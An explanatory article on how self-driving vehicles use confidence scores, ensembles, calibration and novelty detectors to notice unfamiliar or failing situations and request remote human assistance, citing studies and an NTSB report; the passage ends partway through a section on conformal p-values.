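# How self-driving vehicles detect unfamiliar scenes and impending failures in order to ask a remote human for help

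## Remote help and what a vehicle must notice before it can ask

A driverless vehicle carries an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that steers, brakes, accelerates and monitors the road without a human driver. Its makers design it for an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it should be able to drive. Even inside that domain, the ADS sometimes meets a scene it cannot resolve. Road cones may leave it unclear which of two lanes is closed, or a delivery van may block the only lane. Companies that run robotaxis and driverless trucks therefore employ remote staff who can view the vehicle's camera feeds and advise it.

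Remote helpers do not usually watch the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless freight trucks, told US Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote specialists give support when a truck requests it, and Tesla and Waymo described similar arrangements for their robotaxis. Unless a passenger complains, the company may not know anything is wrong until the vehicle asks for help, so the software has to detect its own difficulty. Engineers call a component that does this a monitor. It runs alongside the driving software, scores how far that software can be trusted at the moment, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a set threshold.

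### One request from start to finish

The robotaxi developer Motional described a typical request for help in its letter to Markey. A vehicle meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area. The ADS recognises that the situation is ambiguous, brings the vehicle to a safe stop, and sends the remote centre a request with the context and a proposed plan. A human agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked stretch. The ADS checks its surroundings again when it is about to carry out the plan, and does not proceed if it detects, for example, an object in the planned path. If the agent and the ADS cannot resolve the situation, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send someone in person.

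According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a Waymo vehicle can keep driving on the information it has while a request for help is open, and the scene often clears up before the human has answered. The remote agent sees live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle's software has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. In most exchanges the agent answers a question, such as which lane a row of cones closes. In harder cases the agent can tell the vehicle to use a particular lane, or can draw a path for it to consider.

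*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report published in March by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a real request for remote help. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, apparently all with human drivers, also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable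 cause when it published the report.

In the Austin case, the car stopped and sent the right question, but the human answered wrongly and the check that should have caught the error failed. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned had assured him that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, used the Austin case to cast doubt on that assurance. The assurance is probably sounder when an agent draws a path, because the vehicle's sensors can still detect a cyclist about to enter it. Waymo pointed Markey to a video in which the car holds back from a suggested route for that reason. But when an agent answers a question that the software could not settle, the software has little basis for rejecting the answer.

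### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

The usual definitions come from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In remote assistance, a distant human gives information or advice to a vehicle in driverless operation so that the trip can continue "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". In remote driving, a person who is not in the driver's seat performs driving tasks such as steering, braking or accelerating in real time.

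Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the vehicle's software processes the human input, not by the equipment the operator uses. They divide the software into sensing, planning and acting stages. Input that enters at the sensing or planning stage is remote assistance because the ADS still does the driving, while input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is remote driving. In their example, a vehicle has stopped in front of a shadow and needs to know whether it can drive over it. An operator could answer by turning a steering wheel or pressing a pedal, and this would still count as assistance if the vehicle only interpreted the movement as "there is nothing there".

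Most of the companies that answered Markey rule out remote driving. Tesla allows it as a last resort, but an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can drive the car no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but it had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey in February 2026.

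A session can also begin without a request. Shi and colleagues call assistance reactive when the vehicle asks for it and proactive when a human monitoring the vehicle sees the need first, for example because of a defect. In evaluating a monitor, a request shows that the software detected something, even if the alarm was unjustified, while a session that an operator had to open may show that it detected nothing. Proactive assistance also requires someone to be watching the vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and Tesla's operators cannot connect to a car at will. In such fleets, almost every session has to begin with a request from the vehicle.

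### Unfamiliar, unsure, or about to fail

An alarm can be based on whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the network's output is uncertain, or whether the vehicle is about to fail. People easily confuse these three questions.

Input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it differs from the model's training data. A monitor can estimate this without knowing what the driving software will do. A network is uncertain when its output doesn't clearly favor one answer, as when an object detector gives "bus" a probability of 0.5 and "truck" 0.4. Failure concerns the whole vehicle over the next few seconds, and someone must first define what counts as one, such as a collision or a lane departure. An error in one network may not cause a failure. For example, a detector may mistake a distant mailbox for a bollard without affecting how the vehicle drives.

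Suppose a car drives down a dry, straight street past a new billboard on which a whale wears a business suit. The training data contain nothing like it, so a monitor for unfamiliar input may well raise an alarm. A monitor of the network's confidence does not, because the detector assigns high probabilities to the lane markings and the car ahead. The vehicle is in no danger, so a request for help would waste an agent's time. Two streets later, a child stands half hidden behind a parked van. The street looks like thousands in the training data and the detector reports a clear road with high confidence, yet the car is seconds from a collision. Only a monitor that predicts failure would be useful there, and it has very little evidence to use.

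*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which uses an aircraft's runway detector as its test case, sorts monitors in a similar way. Some check whether the system is still inside its ODD, some check whether an input differs from the training data, and some try to catch inputs that the particular model will get wrong. The paper describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error, since a model can handle a new scene and fail on an ordinary one. It also notes that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, which makes confidence a weaker proxy too.

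*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector to illustrate different causes of error. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a vehicle built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it because few training images contain it. The model may also have missed a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. A monitor that looks only for novelty has a fair chance of detecting the Chinese sign and some chance of detecting the rare one, but nothing in particular would make it react to a sign missed because of training settings.

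A vehicle may need help even when the answer to all three questions is no. When a van blocks the lane, every network may classify the scene with high confidence and no crash may be near, but the planner finds no path that it is allowed to take. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a count of why automated systems in California switched off between December 2020 and November 2021. Object detection was the most common cause, with 708 of 2,629 cases, followed by path planning (for example, around a double-parked vehicle), with 669. These cases were not requests for help, but they suggest that a good share of the trouble lies in planning, where a stuck vehicle is easier to notice than a scene that the software has misread.

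### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers test a monitor by running it on scenes for which they already know the right answer and counting how often it is right or wrong. The table below uses invented numbers for 10,000 scenes, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scenes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless scenes | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

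The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of dangerous scenes that set off the alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless scenes that set off the alarm, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. More than five of every six alarms would be false because harmless scenes are so much more common than dangerous ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 scenes were dangerous and both rates stayed the same, precision would fall below 2%.

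All of these figures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous scenes but raises more false alarms. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous scene scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose two dangerous scenes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The dangerous scene scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

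The AUROC covers every threshold, including those that would send a control room too many alarms, so a high value does not guarantee that any usable setting exists. Many papers therefore also report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive cases (FPR95). Others report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike the AUROC, drops when positive cases are rare. All these measures depend on what the researchers counted as positive. An alarm at the whale billboard is correct in a test of unfamiliarity but false in a test of failure prediction.

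### Why the alarm must come early, or the vehicle must stop first

Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the failure it warns of. A driver in the seat can sometimes act on a short lead time, since they can already see the road and have a foot near the brake. A remote agent needs more time because the request has to reach them, they have to understand an unfamiliar scene, and their answer has to travel back to the vehicle.

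The network accounts for little of the delay. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The whole exchange, including the human's response, takes what the company calls a matter of seconds. If that means five seconds, a car at 35 mph covers about 78 metres and a truck at 65 mph about 145. Waymo told Markey that it does not intend these requests to help with real-time collision avoidance, which it leaves to the automated driving system. In a collision in Santa Monica, for example, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and struck a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent became involved after the impact, to call 911 and later to direct the car to the kerb.

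The vehicle can avoid this problem by stopping first and asking afterwards. J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that the vehicle should reach to lower the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Brecht and colleagues point out that a driverless vehicle has to reach this condition before its ADS disengages. Stopping first shortens the lead time that a monitor has to provide. A car braking gently from 35 mph, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about five seconds and 41 metres to stop, and the remote agent can then take as long as the question requires.

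Stopping only helps if the vehicle stops somewhere safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. Under their assumptions, they judged this fallback unsafe. The paper also describes a vehicle that calls an operator to guide it through a construction site outside its operational design domain. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer steer the vehicle to safety, and the automated driving system is in conditions it wasn't designed for.

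If a truck's request for help goes unanswered, Aurora requires the truck to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office observed that such fallbacks assume the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. For a truck at 65 mph, an alarm is therefore useful only if it comes while a shoulder or an exit is still within reach and the ADS can still drive there.

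## Confidence scores from perception and driving networks

A monitor can take its confidence score from the network it monitors. An object detector gives a score to each object it reports, and a steering network yields one if the vehicle runs it several times on the same image. These scores require no extra sensor or list of dangerous situations. They are useful only if the network's confidence drops when its answers get worse, which often doesn't happen.

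### Softmax probability and entropy

A classification network first computes a raw score for every class it knows. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a network knows only cars, trucks and buses and gives an object the raw scores 9, 3 and 3. The softmax probability of "car" is then 99.5%. The simplest monitor uses the highest probability as its confidence score. Another uses entropy, which takes all the probabilities into account:

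H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. The car above has an entropy of about 0.05 bits. An object that the network rates 50% bus, 40% truck and 10% car has an entropy of 1.36 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes.

Now suppose the camera picks up a horse-drawn carriage, and the training data contained none. The carriage matches a car faintly and the other classes hardly at all, so the raw scores are 2, −4 and −4. The probability of "car" is again 99.5%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities must add up to 100% over the known classes, and no class stands for "none of these". Training rewards a high probability for the right label on the training images, but it doesn't limit the scores for images unlike any of them.

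Many detectors score each class separately, so all the scores for the carriage can be low. If none exceeds the threshold for reporting an object, the detector omits the carriage from its output and the monitor has no low-confidence object to react to. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) makes the same point about detectors in bad weather, noting that nothing reveals a missed object while the vehicle is driving.

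Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested these scores on a small physical car. Their network used one camera image to estimate the probability that the car would still be safely on its indoor track a few steps later. When they darkened the images, blurred them, disturbed the steering and throttle commands, or delayed the processing, the network's AUROC for telling safe from unsafe moments fell from 0.944 to between 0.676 and 0.774. Yet its confidence barely separated normal driving from disturbed driving, with an AUROC of 0.542 for softmax probability and 0.543 for entropy, where 0.5 is chance. The near-tie is expected because, with only two possible answers, the two scores rank images in practically the same order. A small car with 64-by-64-pixel images is very different from a robotaxi, but the disturbances were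 real and were not in the network's training data.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

A network's output can be uncertain for two reasons. Rain on the lens may leave the image ambiguous, and more training would not settle what it shows. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or uncertainty from noise. The network may also never have learned what the scene requires, for example because all its training images showed dry roads. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A remote human agent can supply knowledge that the network lacks, but an agent who sees only the same smeared image may do no better than the software.

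A single softmax output mixes uncertainty caused by ambiguous input with uncertainty caused by the network's lack of knowledge. To isolate lack of knowledge, engineers run several slightly different versions of the network on the same input and measure how much their answers differ. The versions should agree where the training data determined the right answer and differ where it didn't, because each version generalizes differently.

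Monte Carlo dropout gets these versions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. The vehicle then runs the same image through the network perhaps 32 times, with a different random selection switched off each time. A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values, and the vehicle runs each of them once.

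If the n answers are y₁ to yₙ, the monitor computes their mean and variance:

μ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

σ² = ((y₁ − μ)² + (y₂ − μ)² + … + (yₙ − μ)²) / n

The vehicle steers by the mean, and the monitor uses the variance, or its square root, the standard deviation, as the uncertainty score. Suppose five networks in an ensemble give steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees. The mean is 2 degrees. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.02, so the variance is 0.004 and the standard deviation is about 0.06 degrees. On another image, the networks give −6, −1, 2, 5 and 10 degrees. The mean is again 2 degrees, but the squared differences add up to 146, so the variance is 29.2 and the standard deviation is 5.4 degrees. The car would steer the same way in both cases, and only the uncertainty score shows that the networks disagreed widely on the second image.

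For choices between classes or actions, the equivalent calculation uses entropy. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, average the probabilities from all passes, take the entropy of that average, and subtract the average entropy of the individual passes. If four passes each give "brake" and "continue" 50%, the average and every individual pass have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is zero and the uncertainty counts as noise. If two passes give "brake" 100% and the other two give "continue" 100%, the average is still 50–50 and has an entropy of 1 bit, but each pass has an entropy of zero, so the whole bit counts as lack of knowledge.

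Both methods require more computation than running a single network once. Thirty-two dropout passes require 32 runs of every layer in which dropout is active, though a graphics processor can do many of them in parallel. An ensemble of five needs five runs, five sets of weights in memory and five rounds of training. Neither method detects an error that all the versions share. If all five networks in an ensemble were trained on the same images and learned to label a parked trailer as sky, they will all give the same wrong answer.

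### Predicting when a simulated car leaves its track

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether this spread rises early enough to warn of a failure. The driver was DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network that turns a front camera image into a steering angle. It drove at a constant 30 mph on closed tracks in the Udacity simulator, a simple program, and leaving the track counted as a failure. The networks learned from more than 32,000 images, all in sunshine.

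The test contained 265 failures from simulations recorded in earlier research. One set of laps had extreme conditions, with darkness, rain, snow or fog. Another had milder rain, snow and fog. The third was sunny, but the researchers had deliberately introduced faults into DAVE-2's training so that it sometimes drove badly.

For Monte Carlo dropout, Grewal and colleagues tried seven dropout rates from 5% to 35% and nine settings for the number of passes, from 2 to 128. For ensembles, they trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 members. To set a threshold, they took the highest uncertainty score in each one-second stretch of sunny driving, fitted a probability distribution to those scores, and chose a value that ordinary driving should rarely exceed. They then checked whether the score crossed the threshold one, two or three seconds before each failure.

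The table gives averages over the three sets of laps, with each method at its best threshold. The study used the older monitors SelfOracle and ThirdEye for comparison. SelfOracle scores how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of the image regions that influenced the steering.

| Monitor | Precision | Detection rate 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Time per image |
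|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 98% | 95% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 100% | 97% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79% | 100% | 98% | 88% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 94% | 79% | 64% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 93% | 89% | 82% | about 105 times the ensembles' |

Ensembles clearly did best. Dropout caught nearly as many failures but raised far more false alarms, and increasing the number of passes from 32 to 128 did not help. The study ranks methods by a score that gives the detection rate much more weight than precision, so dropout scored 76 out of 100 even though 63% of its alarms were false.

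According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms". That holds for the ensemble of 50 in extreme weather, but the ensembles of 5 and 10 had a precision of only 42% there, so more than half of their alarms were false. The estimate of false alarms is also based on only one sunny simulation for each of the three sets, and the study seems to have used the same simulations to set the thresholds and to count the false alarms. It also chose each method's threshold by its results on the test laps, which inflates the results of every method in the table.

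Even if the thresholds worked exactly as designed, they would produce frequent false alarms. The ensembles' threshold allows a false alarm in 0.1% of one-second stretches, a rate the paper calls negligible. An hour has 3,600 such stretches, so each car in a fleet would raise between three and four false alarms an hour in perfect weather. At the dropout method's 1% rate, it would raise 36.

At 30 mph a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds and needs about 30 metres to stop gently, so three seconds' warning is enough to stop before the point of failure. With one second's warning it has only about 13 metres and must brake more than twice as hard. The ensemble of five detected every failure one second ahead but missed 16% of them three seconds ahead, when the car could still have stopped gently.

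Running five DAVE-2 networks took only 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop processor, but each copy takes up only about 4.7 megabytes. Newer driving networks are much larger. DiffusionDrive, one of the planners discussed below, has 92 million parameters, or roughly 370 megabytes at four bytes each, so five copies would take up about 1.8 gigabytes. *Mimir* (2025), which proposes another end-to-end planner, gives the resources needed to train and deploy several models as the main drawback of ensembles.

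Udacity's tracks are also much simpler than a city street. The task was to stay on the road, so the results don't show how the method would handle a child stepping out from behind a van, and a network that outputs only a steering angle cannot indicate uncertainty about the child. Lane-keeping usually has one right answer, so wide disagreement within an ensemble is a good sign of trouble. In a city, passing a double-parked van and waiting behind it can both be safe, and an ensemble split between them would raise a false alarm. Bad weather in the simulator changes the whole image, whereas a dangerous object may occupy a few dozen pixels. Grewal and colleagues expect that urban driving would require revised methods. The study also did not use the alarms to stop the car. The failures came from recordings, while the ensembles consisted of newly trained networks, so the scores apparently measure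 how much the new networks disagreed about images from an earlier drive.

### Calibration and what happens to it on unfamiliar data

The spread of steering angles has no natural threshold, so Grewal and colleagues had to fit one to sunny laps. A detector's confidence should be easier to use, since 0.8 ought to mean that the detector is right 80% of the time. A detector for which this holds is called calibrated. Researchers measure calibration error by sorting detections into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual precision in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of detections. Suppose a detector reports 60 objects with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are real, and 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are real. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%.

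Engineers usually correct miscalibrated scores with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on data held back from training. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence for the car in the softmax example from 99.5% to 90.9%. For a yes-or-no score, this changes the values but not their order, so it makes a threshold easier to interpret but cannot improve the separation between good and bad predictions. A detector that gave every object a confidence of 0.6 and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not help a monitor tell correct detections from wrong ones.

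Temperature scaling also applies the same correction, derived from familiar data, to every input. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors used across environments, explains that a detector in a new environment may give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones, and that the pattern can differ by class, object size or image region. On Mao and colleagues' small car, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error under the four disturbances only from 0.274 to 0.218. Their method, which lowers confidence further when the camera images look abnormal, reduced it to 0.116.

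*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) measured the same effect in 3D object detectors, using the public city-driving dataset nuScenes and a version of it with simulated faults and bad weather. The camera-based detector's calibration error rose from 8.6% on normal data to 13.0% on degraded data, and the lidar-based detector's rose from 15.5% to 22.5%. A single temperature reduced the camera detector's error on degraded data only to 12.3%. Fitting a separate, more flexible correction for each object class reduced it to 7.4%, which is still higher than the 3.0% the same correction achieved on normal data.

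The study also casts doubt on how far Grewal and colleagues' results carry over to object detection. On normal data, six dropout passes and an ensemble of six networks both had a slightly larger calibration error than the plain detector. They were also less accurate. The camera detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 38.3 to 36.9 with dropout and to 33.2 with the ensemble. Five steering angles are easy to average, but six lists of boxes first have to be matched to one another, and in crowded scenes the matching step merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers into one object. The problem may lie in the merging rather than in ensembles, but any monitor for a detector has to solve it.

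The confidence threshold that decides which objects a detector reports also works less well in unfamiliar conditions. Taylor and colleagues took a standard camera detector, YOLOv8x, and looked for the highest threshold that would keep the average share of missed objects within 20%. They used conformal risk control, a method that guarantees this limit as long as the new images come from the same conditions as the images used to set the threshold. The threshold they set on clear days missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A vehicle would filter out many of these by comparing successive frames, so there would be fewer false requests for help than false detections. Even so, lowering the threshold is unlikely to make up for poor vision at night by itself. Using separate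 thresholds also requires identifying the conditions the car is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that the researchers tried could not reliably detect fog. The work is at an early stage, and part of its evaluation is not yet done.

### End-to-end planners

Uncertainty measured over several passes through a planning network gives some information about which vehicles will fail. Marvi and colleagues ran five dropout passes on a network that drives simulated vehicles through traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, then ranked the vehicles by uncertainty. In the least uncertain tenth, 1.01% crashed, left the road or did not reach their goal, compared with 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. An alarm for every vehicle in the most uncertain tenth would still be false about 85 times out of 100. The network also received the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users instead of camera images,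 so it could not fail by misreading a scene. Many newer systems use an end-to-end planner, a network that goes from sensor data to a driving path without separately built modules in between. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) added a simple rule based on uncertainty to such a planner, and the planner's driving score in the CARLA simulator rose by 1.7%.

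Planners may also fail to use the uncertainty that perception networks report. *SUPER-AD* (2025) argues that the planner usually cannot tell when perception is uncertain, and shows failures that began with overconfident predictions. Forecasts of what other road users will do can also be overconfident. In one case from *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), the forecasting model Trajectron++ gave no weight to the possibility that a car behind would turn right, so the planner put its safety margins in the wrong places and left a dangerous direction unprotected. The forecast contained no sign of uncertainty that a monitor could have used.

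Other crashes happen even though the car has detected the other vehicle. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer et al., 2026) examined collisions of two end-to-end planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, in a simulator that puts another vehicle in the car's way. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%. A vehicle counted as detected if the planner's own perception picked it up at least half the time at distances between 5 and 35 metres. The researchers did not record how confident those detections were, but a monitor based on the detector's confidence would probably not have raised an alarm before most of these crashes.

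Seyam and colleagues trained each planner further on fifty generated near-collisions, changing only the planning part. This roughly halved each planner's collision rate, from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive, which points to missing knowledge in the planning part. An ensemble of planning networks ought to reveal this kind of uncertainty, although the study did not test whether one would.

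## Measuring how far a scene lies from the training data

A novelty monitor compares each new camera image with the driving network's training images and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. It does not use the network's confidence, and many designs need no access to the network's internals. Engineers can build one without recordings of crashes. These monitors rely on the assumption that a vehicle gets into trouble mainly in scenes unlike its training data.

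### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input. The encoder, its first half, reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and the decoder, its second half, rebuilds the image from that list. The list is much too short to store every pixel, so the network has to rely on patterns that recur in the training images, such as grey asphalt at the bottom and lane markings that converge towards the horizon. When an image breaks those patterns, the copy usually comes out worse. The monitor's score is the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the N pixel values x of the image and the values x′ of the copy:

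e = ((x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + … + (x_N − x′_N)²) / N

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the autoencoder's copy has 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the mean squared error is 0.005. If the autoencoder instead produces four pixels of 0.5 because it has never seen such a pattern, the error is 0.05, ten times as large. Training the autoencoder to copy familiar images well does not guarantee that it will copy unfamiliar ones badly, so researchers have to test how much the error rises.

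SelfOracle, the monitor Grewal and colleagues used for comparison, works this way. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes how it sets its threshold. The autoencoder copies images from normal, sunny driving, and the researchers fit a gamma distribution to the errors. This distribution covers positive quantities and has a long right tail, which suits a sum of many squared differences. For one of their autoencoders, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error was 15/392, or about 0.038. An engineer who accepts false alarms in 5% of normal cases sets the threshold at the value that 5% of the distribution exceeds, here about 0.056. For 1%, the threshold is about 0.065. SelfOracle also averages the errors of the last few frames so that one odd image does not set off the alarm.

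Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in the Udacity simulator with three driving networks, including DAVE-2, on three tracks under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each. The conditions were the sunshine of the training images, nightfall, rain, snow, fog, and nightfall combined with each of the three kinds of weather. A failure meant a collision or leaving the road. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds, and counted a window as dangerous if a failure followed after a further 50 frames. An alarm therefore had to come more than four seconds before the failure to count as a hit. The table shows the results for DAVE-2 with a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives a range for each number and whose decoder works from a random draw within that range.

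| Intended false alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarm rate, normal conditions | False alarm rate, changed light and weather | Precision, changed light and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 149 of 196 (76%) | 4.2% | 13.4% | 33% |
| 1% | 107 of 196 (55%) | 0.3% | 5.8% | 37% |

With the gamma fit, the false alarm rate in sunshine stayed below the intended figure at both settings. In changed light and weather, the rate was about three times as high at the 5% setting and about nineteen times as high at the 1% setting. These false alarms occurred while the car was driving without trouble through rain, dusk or fog. About two of every three alarms were false, even though the tests contained far more failures than real driving would.

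A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. Moving it from 5% to 1% lowered detection by 21 percentage points. Below 1%, Stocco and Calzana write, the detection and false alarm rates both fall close to zero, "making the misbehaviour predictor useless". Their introduction gives the 77% of failures caught across the three networks alongside a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions, but their results table shows a 4.6% false alarm rate for the setting that caught 77%.

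Another variant used a network that predicts the next image from the preceding ones. On DAVE-2 its AUROC was 0.903, against 0.902 for the VAE, so the two ranked dangerous windows above harmless ones equally well. But with a threshold meant to give false alarms in about 5% of windows in normal conditions, the variant raised none and caught only 8% of the failures, so the fitted curve had evidently put the threshold much too high.

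SelfOracle predicted failures up to six seconds ahead with little loss of accuracy. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because their simulated weather worsened gradually, over a 60-second cycle, and the images were already abnormal long before the car left the road. Images would not show such early signs of a sudden hazard, such as a child running into the street.

Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, used the same simulator, and their alarm made the car slow down, brake hard or leave autonomous mode. The unfamiliar conditions were again rain, fog and snow on a track. They set the alarm threshold at a fixed reconstruction error of 0.05, above which they had seen the car begin to stray from the middle of its lane. The best version predicted 83% of DAVE-2's failures, and across the networks the interventions prevented 89% of the predicted failures. If the 89% also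 held for DAVE-2, the monitor would have prevented about 74% of that network's failures.

### Distance to stored or learned examples

A monitor can measure how far an image lies from the training images, instead of testing whether a network can copy it. The direct method is to add up the image's distances from the k most similar training images. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, timed this method for a braking system, using 8,160 training images and k = 10. It took about two seconds per camera image, but the system received a new image every 50 milliseconds.

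They therefore trained a network to do most of the computation in advance. In deep support vector data description (SVDD), a neural network maps each image to a point in a space with fewer dimensions, and training pulls the points for all the training images towards one centre. The score for a new image is the squared distance of its point from the centre. Only the centre and the network's weights have to stay in memory, and the calculation took about 2.4 milliseconds. The VAE they tested as an alternative needed about 31 milliseconds to make ten copies of an image and about 65 to make twenty, so making twenty is too slow for a camera that delivers an image every 50 milliseconds.

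Another solution is to store only a few typical images, called memories. A memory-based detector built for the same simulated braking task keeps 141 of about 2,000 training images, chosen so that nearly every training image is similar to at least one of them. It scores a new image by its distance from the nearest memory, using a structural similarity index that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches instead of subtracting one pixel from another. The detector can also show an engineer the nearest memory and highlight the parts of the new image that differ from it, such as a cyclist where the training images had only cars.

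A distance also needs a threshold, because a value such as 14 is meaningless by itself. Engineers could fit a curve to the distances, as SelfOracle does with reconstruction errors, but the fit may be poor. Conformal anomaly detection ranks the distances instead.

### Conformal p-values

According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025), Laxhammar introduced conformal anomaly detection in 2014, and Laxhammar and Falkman introduced an inductive version in 2015. Both dealt with the paths of moving objects. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos applied the inductive version to camera images from simulated cars.

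Before the vehicle drives, engineers divide the training data into two parts. They use the larger part to train the scoring network, for example a VAE or an SVDD network. They then score every image in the smaller part, the calibration set, and store the scores. On the road, the monitor scores each new image and counts how many of the n calibration scores are at least as high. If k of them are, the p-value is

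p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

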